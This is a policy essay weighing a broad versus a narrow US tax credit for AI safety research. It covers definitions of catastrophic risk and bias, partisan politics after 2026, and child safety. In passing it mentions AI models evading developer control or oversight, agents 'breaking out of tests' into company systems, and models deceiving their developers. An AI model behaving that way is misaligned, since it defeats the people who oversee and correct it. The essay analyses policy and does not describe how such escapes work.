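Adding subjects to the list gives companies more opportunities to relabel ordinary work as qualifying research. The risk is greatest for subjects that resemble work companies already spend heavily on. Data privacy is one example, because every big technology company pays lawyers and engineers to comply with privacy law. ARI's category of human-AI collaboration may be worse, since a developer could describe much of the design work on a chatbot as research into how people and AI systems work together. Differential privacy and the search for hidden biases are safer, because they use distinctive methods that a specialist can recognise.

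A narrow credit is also vulnerable to relabelling in its most important category, alignment research. The training that makes a model safe is nearly identical to the training that makes it follow instructions, which customers pay for. If a developer with Anthropic's computing bill passed off 1% of it as alignment research, it would gain $47 million over nine months. Fairness teams are unlikely to spend enough to allow relabelling on that scale. Companies have few costs they could pass off as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because such tests have little commercial use.

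Some companies relabel their research only because the credit is narrow. For example, a company might add a sentence about future systems to its description of a study of biased lending. A broad credit would remove the reason to do this. It wouldn't save money, because the company receives the credit either way, but the IRS wouldn't have to argue about the researchers' motives, and public records of what the credit paid for would be more accurate.

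The number of eligible companies may matter more than the number of eligible research topics. Many of the specialist firms that make hiring and lending software are small. If Congress made them eligible, the credit would reach the companies most likely to respond to a subsidy, judging by the study of 20 countries. But these firms also resemble the claimants who caused most of Britain's losses, and the IRS could not examine each one as closely as it could examine OpenAI or Google.

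## Where governments and companies have already drawn the line

Congress could adapt an existing boundary between severe risk and bias. Since 2023 the British and American governments, the European Union, California, New York and most leading AI developers have listed the AI risks they treat as severe, and nearly all of them address discrimination separately or leave it out. They wrote these lists to divide work between offices or to decide what developers must do, not to allocate a subsidy. Some of the wording would work well in a tax credit, but some would cause problems.

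### Security institutes in Britain and the United States

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI models for the government. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study threats including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

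The British government separated security and crime from bias, whatever the scale of the harm. Its list includes fraud and child abuse, which are serious crimes but not catastrophes in the sense that supporters of a narrow credit mean. A credit based on that list would pay for software that detects AI-written scam messages, which a credit for catastrophic-risk research would probably exclude.

Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He argued that the new name reflected what the team had always done, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department handled those questions through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to tackle bias. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, is less convinced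 that the institute's work stayed the same, because it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Both accounts could be accurate if the institute made that pledge but spent most of its time on other work.

Kyle's approach is a useful precedent for a narrow credit because it does not depend on belittling fairness research. Congress could likewise limit the credit to severe risks and support fairness research through grants. But the comparison holds only if those grants exist, and a promise to fund fairness research later would help it much less than including it in the credit's scope clause.

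The American government followed in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from hostile countries.

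The American list names neither bias nor loss of human control. Kyle, by contrast, acknowledged in his statement that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The word "demonstrable" may be another obstacle for research on control, much of which concerns what a future model might do. If Congress defined qualifying research by the center's priorities, it could exclude the subject that many supporters of a narrow credit care about most.

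The center's priorities could also change quickly, because it owes its present form to a cabinet member's decision. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its third name since 2023. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte considered $20 million too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. The full House had not yet voted on the bill.

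The center's budget matters because the IRS would probably need technical help to judge claims for a safety credit, and the center is an obvious source. A 25% credit on $100 million of research would cost more than the center's proposed budget. The center could hardly review such claims thoroughly without more staff.

### Europe's four mandatory risks

The European Union came closest to grouping discrimination with weapons risks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to such models' advanced capabilities and can spread widely, with effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In EU law, fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination.

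A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but those who sign the chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using personalised deception to change the beliefs of a large population

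The experts who drafted the code had originally included large-scale discrimination. Their third draft, published in March 2025, moved it and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list of risks, which developers were only required to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission. They mainly argued that the Act names fundamental rights, so the people writing guidance on it had no authority to make that part optional.

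One can reasonably argue that the AI Act's drafters left discrimination to the part of the law best suited to it, the separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. A model does not need advanced capabilities to discriminate, as the audit of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, and the harm usually depends on what someone uses it for. The argument is weak in that one general-purpose model may be used in thousands of hiring tools, and the companies that use it often can't inspect or change it.

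The final code kept discrimination off the list of four but did not make assessing it entirely optional. Signatories must also consider wider categories of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, determine whether their models pose any other systemic risks, and assess any they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The Commission has had power under the Act to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

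Europe's combination of a short fixed list of risks and a duty to look for others would work badly in a tax credit. Under the code, each additional risk a developer identifies brings it more work and scrutiny, so the danger is that it will identify too few. A credit could instead bring in money for each additional risk, so a clause covering "any other systemic risk" would encourage companies to claim that their existing engineering work addresses one.

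### Catastrophe and discrimination in state law

California has the most precise definition. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

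1. given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
3. evaded the control of its developer or user

Both parts of the definition exclude ordinary discrimination. If a lending model overcharged minority borrowers by $2 billion over six years, the total would exceed the threshold, but it would come from millions of separate decisions, and charging too much interest is not normally theft. A medical model that gave 60 patients fatal advice in one day would probably also fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers.

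New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The choice between 100 casualties and California's 50 seems largely arbitrary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

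The casualty figures would be of little use in a tax credit. A regulator can count the victims of an incident, but an IRS inspector would be assessing research meant to prevent casualties, and nobody could say whether a study of virus design had averted 40 deaths or 40,000. The three kinds of conduct are more helpful because an inspector with technical advice could decide whether a project was about weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or evading control without estimating the size of any disaster.

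Federal lawmakers have started to use the same language. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, would require assessments of catastrophic risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If it passed, a tax credit could use its definition of "catastrophic", so companies could apply the same definition in their safety reports and tax returns.

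States regulate discrimination by AI through separate laws that define discrimination differently. California's civil rights agency has applied the state's employment discrimination rules to automated hiring since October 2025. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators later delayed from taking effect, defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Texas bars people from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under its law a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

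A fairness audit generally measures outcomes. If it finds that a hiring tool unintentionally favours white-sounding names by two percentage points, the result could be evidence of discrimination under Colorado's definition but would not be enough to show it under Texas's. A federal credit for research on "discriminatory outcomes" would have to work in both states, so Congress could not assume that the phrase has one meaning. It could define the term or refer to existing federal civil rights law.

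### What developers' own frameworks cover

Most leading developers publish a Responsible Scaling Policy or a similar framework. A company might promise to improve its protection against theft before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks differ in name and structure but converge on weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most set no threshold for racial disparities in housing, employment or criminal justice.

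They found two exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Both show that a developer can address both kinds of risk in one document.

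Silva and Oduro regard the usual omission of bias from these frameworks as evidence of whose harm the industry takes seriously. Another explanation is that the frameworks link safeguards to dangerous abilities, and discrimination does not require a particular level of ability. A weak model can discriminate, and a stronger one may do so less. A company might therefore handle bias through its normal testing instead, but that is no reason to leave bias research out of a tax credit, which pays for work on models at any level of ability.

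Companies can also easily change their lists of risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and left the subject to its other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. If a statute defined qualifying research as work on the risks in a company's published framework, each company would decide which of its research qualified. A company the size of Meta could gain millions of dollars in tax credits by adding a paragraph about data privacy to its framework.

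ARI would require a claimant's framework to include strategies for reducing bias, and by Silva and Oduro's account most existing frameworks would not qualify. Developers could comply by adding a short section on bias, so the requirement would probably lead them to write more about bias without doing much more research on it.

### Who decides what "bias" means

A broad credit also has a problem, because the federal government has changed what it means by bias. In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would help the new AI Safety Institute with research. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) listed 17 areas of expertise that members could offer, including AI fairness, AI safety, responsible AI and "socio-technical methodologies", which study a technology together with the people who use it.

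In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new version of their agreement. As Smith (2025) relays in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, the new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of expected skills and added an instruction for scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

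The consortium's public joining page now matches that account. In October 2026 NIST listed 11 areas of expertise there. It had removed fairness, safety, responsible AI, socio-technical methods, red-teaming, trustworthy AI and the study of how people work with AI, and had added security vulnerabilities. It kept governance, interpretability, psychometrics and economic analysis, so it had not removed everything that resembled social science.

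*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump issued in July 2025, requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that developers build into models. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

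The order's list of what DEI involves is more complicated than its title suggests. It includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological concepts that developers might build into a model, but it also includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex. An official who followed the order could therefore welcome Gao and colleagues' finding that most newer hiring models favour Black-sounding names, yet be suspicious of a nearly identical audit that started from the theory of unconscious bias.

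In December 2025, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explained how agencies should apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending. His memo repeats the principle of neutrality but drops the words "such as DEI", and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that "woke" appears only in the title of the order. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had earlier said that DEI was the order's main target.

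The memo lists the evidence agencies can request from a company about its models. Its example of a "bias evaluation" is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, like the one Anthropic published. It also lists a benchmark that measures bias on both ambiguous and straightforward questions, which could describe the older kind of test for stereotyped answers, such as Anthropic's book-club question. The guidance emphasizes political slant but does not quite exclude discrimination. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

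A second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 16 December, directly criticizes state laws against algorithmic discrimination and creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It claims that Colorado's ban may force models to give false answers to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This claim puts tax credit eligibility at greater risk for research on reducing bias than for research on measuring it. Counting callbacks doesn't change a model, but an edit that brings selection rates closer together changes its answers, and an official who accepted the order's reasoning could regard that as making the model less truthful.

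If Congress offered a credit for "research on bias in AI systems" and said no more, the Treasury would write the detailed rules, and two administrations could treat the same projects very differently.

| Project | If "bias" means discrimination | If "bias" means ideological slant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing callbacks for Black-sounding and white-sounding names | Qualifies | Uncertain |
| Editing a hiring model to narrow the gap between groups | Qualifies | Probably refused |
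| Testing whether a model helps both political sides equally | Probably refused | Qualifies |
| Stopping an image generator from changing the race of historical figures | Uncertain | Qualifies |

NIST has since used "bias" in a third sense. In May 2026 it relaunched the consortium with six task groups, including one called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. That group works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST does not mention discrimination or politics in its description of the group.

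ARI's memo refers to discriminatory outcomes, which is safer than the single word "bias", though Haykel's rewording loses some of that precision. Even "discriminatory" is open to dispute over whether intent matters. ARI also wants the credit to last ten years. If it began in 2027, it would span the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, and nobody can predict how the Treasury would interpret "bias" after either one.

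Courts could limit how an administration defines "safety." The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A company that lost its credit for a fairness audit could sue. But outsiders can rarely challenge someone else's tax break, so probably no one could sue if the Treasury read the credit generously to cover tests of political slant.

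Litigation is also slow, and a subsidy works only if companies expect to receive it. The IRS normally has three years to question a tax return. A developer that claimed the credit for a 2027 hiring study might have to defend the claim to an administration that took office in January 2029. That risk would make the credit worth less to the company, just as an unpredictable rate would. A developer that claimed the credit for tests of political bias would face the same risk if the next administration preferred the older meaning.

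A narrow credit can't rely on the term "AI safety", since NIST deleted it from the list along with "AI fairness". More specific terms have lasted better. The consortium's six groups include one on chemical and biological security that NIST revived from the original consortium, and those risks appear in British, European and Californian documents too. A statute that names weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is less exposed to a change of government than one that relies on "safety". A clause that named the groups to compare and the decisions to examine, such as hiring and lending, would give fairness research the same protection.

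Defining the credit's scope by reference to an agency document is as risky as defining it in loose words. Kraus notes that in July 2025 the administration recommended, in its AI Action Plan, removing DEI, misinformation and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies follow. If the credit covered "the risks identified in the NIST framework", NIST could shrink or enlarge it by editing the framework, without a vote in Congress.

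Even the term "artificial intelligence" has changed in government use. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace it with "superintelligence", although some still use the old term. NIST's joining page now invites experts in "Super Intelligence Governance". Developers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds, so a credit for "superintelligence research" might cover every AI product on the market or none of them, depending on which meaning a reader of the law applied.

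## Which coalition could pass a broad or a narrow credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) dropped the word "bias" from the second text of its plan. The first, a March 2025 memo, lists "Bias and Fairness" among the research areas, meaning methods for finding and reducing "discriminatory outcomes". Haykel's later, longer explanation lists only "Fairness" and gives it a different meaning. He made a similar change to the safety framework that each claimant would have to publish.

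| | March 2025 memo | Haykel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the research area | Bias and Fairness | Fairness |
| What it covers | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits |
| Position in the list of eight areas | Fourth | Seventh |
| What the company's framework must include | Bias mitigation strategies | Strategies to ensure fair treatment of users |
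| Name of the framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |

Haykel does not explain the changes. ARI may have wanted to avoid a word that many Republicans disliked. It had written the plan for a budget bill that Republicans controlled, while the Trump administration was removing fairness from its own lists of AI work. Haykel also added a national-security argument that the memo lacks. He argues that being able to control what developers build becomes more important as they get closer to artificial general intelligence.

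But ARI does not seem to have thought at first that the word "bias" would ruin the plan's chances. Axios reported that the group was about to take the plan to Republicans with bias still among its subjects. Haykel also replaced Anthropic's name for a safety framework with OpenAI's, a change with no obvious partisan purpose, so he may simply have been rewriting the memo for a wider audience.

People who disagree about bias could all support the new wording. "Fair treatment of users" might appeal both to a conservative who thinks chatbots lecture him and to a civil-rights lawyer. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat on her party's House AI commission, has used similar language. An article on Rep. Lieu's office website quotes her as wanting "every American" to share in AI's benefits, and she also pointed to her work on civil rights. Vague wording may help a bill pass, but the Treasury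 would later have to settle the disagreement.

A broad scope had little tactical value in 2025. Republicans held both chambers and could pass the budget bill without Democratic votes, so including research that appealed mainly to Democrats could not have saved the credit and might have lost it some Republican support.

### The votes after the 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an early Associated Press count in which they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. If Democrats held those seats and every member voted, a tax credit could become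 law in three ways.

| Route | Senate | House | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget reconciliation | 51 votes; no Republicans needed | 218 votes; no Republicans needed | Must accept the bill |
| Ordinary bill | 60 votes to end debate; 4 Republicans needed | 218 votes; no Republicans needed | Must accept the bill |
| Overriding a veto | 67 votes; 11 Republicans needed | 290 votes; 29 Republicans needed | Can't stop the bill |

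A broad scope would appeal mostly to Democrats, who will already have a majority. They would still need support from Trump or from many Republicans in both chambers. Under reconciliation, the party could lose five senators and 43 representatives and still pass the credit, so a broad scope helps only if many Democrats would otherwise refuse to give AI companies a tax break. Including fairness research might persuade some of them.

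Trump may not accept any AI safety law. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted there, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, partly because Democrats could attach it to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Hashim suspects the scale of the defeat could lead Trump to sign something he would have rejected a year ago.

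A tax credit might be easier for Trump to accept than a mandate because it doesn't require companies to do anything. In 2025, Axios similarly judged that lawmakers would find incentives more palatable than regulation. But Trump has ordered agencies to avoid "woke AI", which would give him an obvious reason to reject a credit for research on discrimination.

The credit would also need support from lawmakers who have had little to do with AI. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, its main bipartisan AI safety bill, to its commerce and science committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee write tax law, so the members who know most about AI safety would have to persuade colleagues there who have many other uses for the money.

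### What the AI bills cover

Most of the prominent AI safety proposals in Congress in 2026 were about catastrophes:

- The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and excludes ordinary discrimination. The largest developers would have to give an independent verifier access to their records at any time.
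- The same six representatives published a longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main subjects as model safety and effects on the workforce.
- A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Lieu says the aim is to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
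- In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated with Republicans over a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models assess, report and reduce serious risks, as KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) relates.

The Senate negotiators seem to have wanted a general duty rather than a list of harms. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, separately pushed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks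 stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's main Democratic sponsor, is already revising it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she describes an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" and wants the new version to let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. Discrimination is not a main subject of any of the proposals.

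In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards and independent audits of advanced models. The letter refers to catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks and does not mention bias or a tax credit. In March 2025, ARI was promoting a tax incentive to Republicans because they would not consider regulation. Now that regulation looks possible, ARI, the credit's best-known supporter, has less reason to work for it.

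Because there is consensus on catastrophic risk, a narrow credit would fit naturally into a larger bill. A law that requires developers to reduce such risks could also subsidise research into how to reduce them, though not the assessments it requires.

### What breadth could win

A broader credit gives more groups a reason to support it. Civil-rights organisations might back it for the fairness research, consumer groups for the privacy research, and unions for the studies of AI's effect on jobs. These groups have members and lobbyists in districts where few people have heard of alignment research. Tax breaks often last because many people benefit from them, and a credit used by only a handful of AI labs would have few defenders if a future Congress needed money.

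But these groups have mostly asked for regulation rather than a tax credit. Civil-rights organisations backed the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced in 2024. It would require independent evaluations of algorithms that make important decisions about people. These organisations are unlikely to accept a tax credit for voluntary audits as a substitute. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that union leaders at the AFL-CIO's convention in June called for significant regulation of AI. A union that fears its members will lose their jobs to AI has little reason to campaign for lower taxes on the companies that build it.

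ARI's eight areas also don't match what Democrats talked about in 2026. The news site NOTUS found that many focused on the energy costs of data centres. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, campaigned on job losses, data centres, children's safety online and the use of AI to set prices. A Democratic strategist quoted in Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) said candidates were responding to parents' worries about screen time and mental health. Trahan says voters want the government to deal with jobs, attacks by criminals or other hostile users, and responsibility for AI agents that hurt people.

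Discrimination is not prominent in any of these accounts. A broad credit designed to attract Democrats in 2027 might therefore give more space to children and jobs than ARI's plan does. It's also unclear how much any party would gain politically from it. Trahan argues that AI helped Democrats win, while Hashim thinks it did not decide people's votes outside certain local contests.

### Whether extreme risks distract people from present harms

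Some supporters of a broad credit also argue that attention to extreme risks distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extreme risks has this effect on individuals.

Three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, tested whether extreme AI risks distract people from immediate harms. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, some people read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI. If extreme risks do distract people, those who had read about them should have rated immediate harms lower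 than the control group did.

The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. The first two rows use a 1-to-5 scale, and the others use a 1-to-10 scale.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 | +0.07 |
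| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the risk of chance findings. Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant after that adjustment. People who read about extinction became more worried about it, and in the first experiment they also became slightly more worried about immediate harm.

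The one contrary result is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran with more participants, partly to check the earlier results.

The participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which supports the claim that voters can see present harms more easily. But they answered in early 2024, before AI agents had broken out of tests and into real companies' systems, and views may have changed since.

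These experiments can't settle how Congress behaves, because its time and money are limited in a way that a survey respondent's concern is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, likewise notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extreme risk affects institutions' agendas and funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social harms less visible.

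The bills of 2026 are consistent with that argument, since they deal with catastrophes and contain little about discrimination. But they would show displacement only if there were reason to think Congress would otherwise have acted on discrimination. The Republican majority was unlikely to do so, with or without warnings about extinction.

### The everything-bagel argument

A common argument against adding goals to a subsidy comes from the journalist Ezra Klein. In his April 2023 New York Times column, *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, he criticised Democrats for loading public projects with so many worthy aims that the projects became slow and expensive.

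One of Klein's examples was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion to bring chip manufacturing to the United States. The Commerce Department told companies that wanted more than $150 million to submit a plan for providing childcare to their workers. It also asked applicants about their use of small suppliers and their effect on the climate, among other things. Klein worried that each condition made it harder to build chip factories at a competitive cost, which was what Congress was paying for, though he did not object to childcare itself.

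Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, replied that childcare would help to build the factories because the industry was short of workers and could not recruit enough women without it. David Dayen, in *A Liberalism That Builds Power* (2023), defended the wider approach by arguing that good jobs, domestic production and lower emissions are inseparable goals. The conditions did not stop the programme. By January 2025 the department had agreed awards worth more than $30 billion, and a new factory in Arizona was producing advanced chips. That doesn't show how much the conditions slowed construction, because nobody knows how quickly companies would have built without them.

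Klein's argument applies only partly to ARI's plan. Every large applicant had to meet the childcare rule, but a longer list of eligible research gives companies more choices without requiring anything of them. A developer that cares only about alignment can ignore the entry on privacy. The requirement that each claimant's published framework include an entry on fair treatment is closer to the childcare rule. Congress could remove that requirement and still let fairness research qualify. A longer list would then dilute the credit only if Congress capped the total amount of credits.

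Additional goals can also weaken political support for a subsidy. The same CHIPS Act created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories, with no childcare requirement. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to get rid of the act, whose grants he considered wasteful. Four months later, Republicans raised the tax credit to 35%. Chip companies lobbied hard for that increase, and Republicans generally prefer tax cuts to grants, so the lack of social conditions doesn't fully explain it. Still, the increase suggests that a subsidy with one purpose can keep its support after the party that created it loses power.

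A security argument could give a narrow AI credit the same advantage. Republicans who would not vote for a fairness subsidy have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and research on stopping AI-assisted cyberattacks is easy to present as part of competition with China. The risk is that the credit would cover only research that can be justified on security grounds. Many supporters of a narrow credit consider research on detecting deception by a company's own models essential, but it is harder to present as defence against a foreign enemy.

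### Child safety as common ground

Child safety attracts support from people who are divided over the word "bias." ARI's September letter says further rules on children's use of chatbots deserve Congress's attention. Its signatories include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, as well as Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for minors. Even Trump's order against state AI laws exempted child-safety laws from the federal override it proposed. The FRONTIER Act would also preserve state laws that protect minors.

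Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida, a Republican-led state, did so in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, but the lawsuits show that officials can pursue present harms from AI without starting an argument about race or political bias.

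Some of the relevant research also has a good technical case. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That is dangerous for a suicidal teenager who talks to it for hours, and also a problem for anyone who lets an AI agent work alone for days. A method for keeping a model's behaviour stable over long periods might help with both. Developing it would be computer science, so the social-science exclusion would not stop a company from claiming the credit for it.

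Child safety could therefore replace fairness as the part of a broader credit that deals with present harms. That would be a bad trade for Democrats who care mainly about discrimination. Child safety research would do nothing for an adult whom a hiring tool rejects because of her race, and a coalition satisfied with child safety might lose interest in cases like hers.

Agreement about protecting children also has limits. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Some opponents feared that officials would use it to restrict material about gay and transgender people, while others objected to its effect on free speech. A credit for research on "harm to minors" could cause the same dispute, because a conservative and a liberal administration might disagree about what harms a child. Research on suicide, sexual exploitation and dangerous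 medical advice would be easier to agree on.

The lawsuits make the subject more popular but also make a subsidy harder to defend. A company accused of misleading parents already has a strong reason to improve its product, so the credit might pay for work it would have done anyway. OpenAI has already said that ChatGPT is safe for children, so voters might also ask why they should cover a quarter of the cost of finding out whether it is.

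### The industry's interest and the objection to paying it

AI companies would generally prefer a broad credit because more of their existing spending would qualify. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on alignment, $20 million on fairness and $140 million on privacy. At 25%, a narrow credit covering only alignment would pay it $10 million, and a broad one covering all three would pay it $50 million. The developer could get the extra $40 million without starting any new projects, so its tax department and a civil-rights group might lobby for the same clause for different reasons.

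In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. Such alliances can be effective because one side supplies a respectable argument and the other supplies money. A member of Congress should still check which side would be affected if the clause were removed.

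The companies do not all want the same thing, however. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that groups affiliated with Public First, a political network that favours AI safeguards, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June. Molly White, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks the contest between rival AI political groups mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google have paid for other campaigns. According to Hashim, pro-safety groups did well in November, while Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, lost the one competitive race it entered. Members of Congress may now have less to fear from opposing the industry, and less need to offer it a tax break in return for accepting regulation.

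Many people will object to a credit of any scope because it gives public money to the companies that create the danger. The orphan drug credit avoided this objection because drug companies had not caused the rare diseases. An AI developer that builds a model capable of evading oversight and then claims 25% of the cost of studying the problem is more like a factory asking to be paid to measure its own pollution. Trahan writes that Americans are tired of letting AI companies "grade their own homework", and subsidizing their internal research could sound like paying them to do so.

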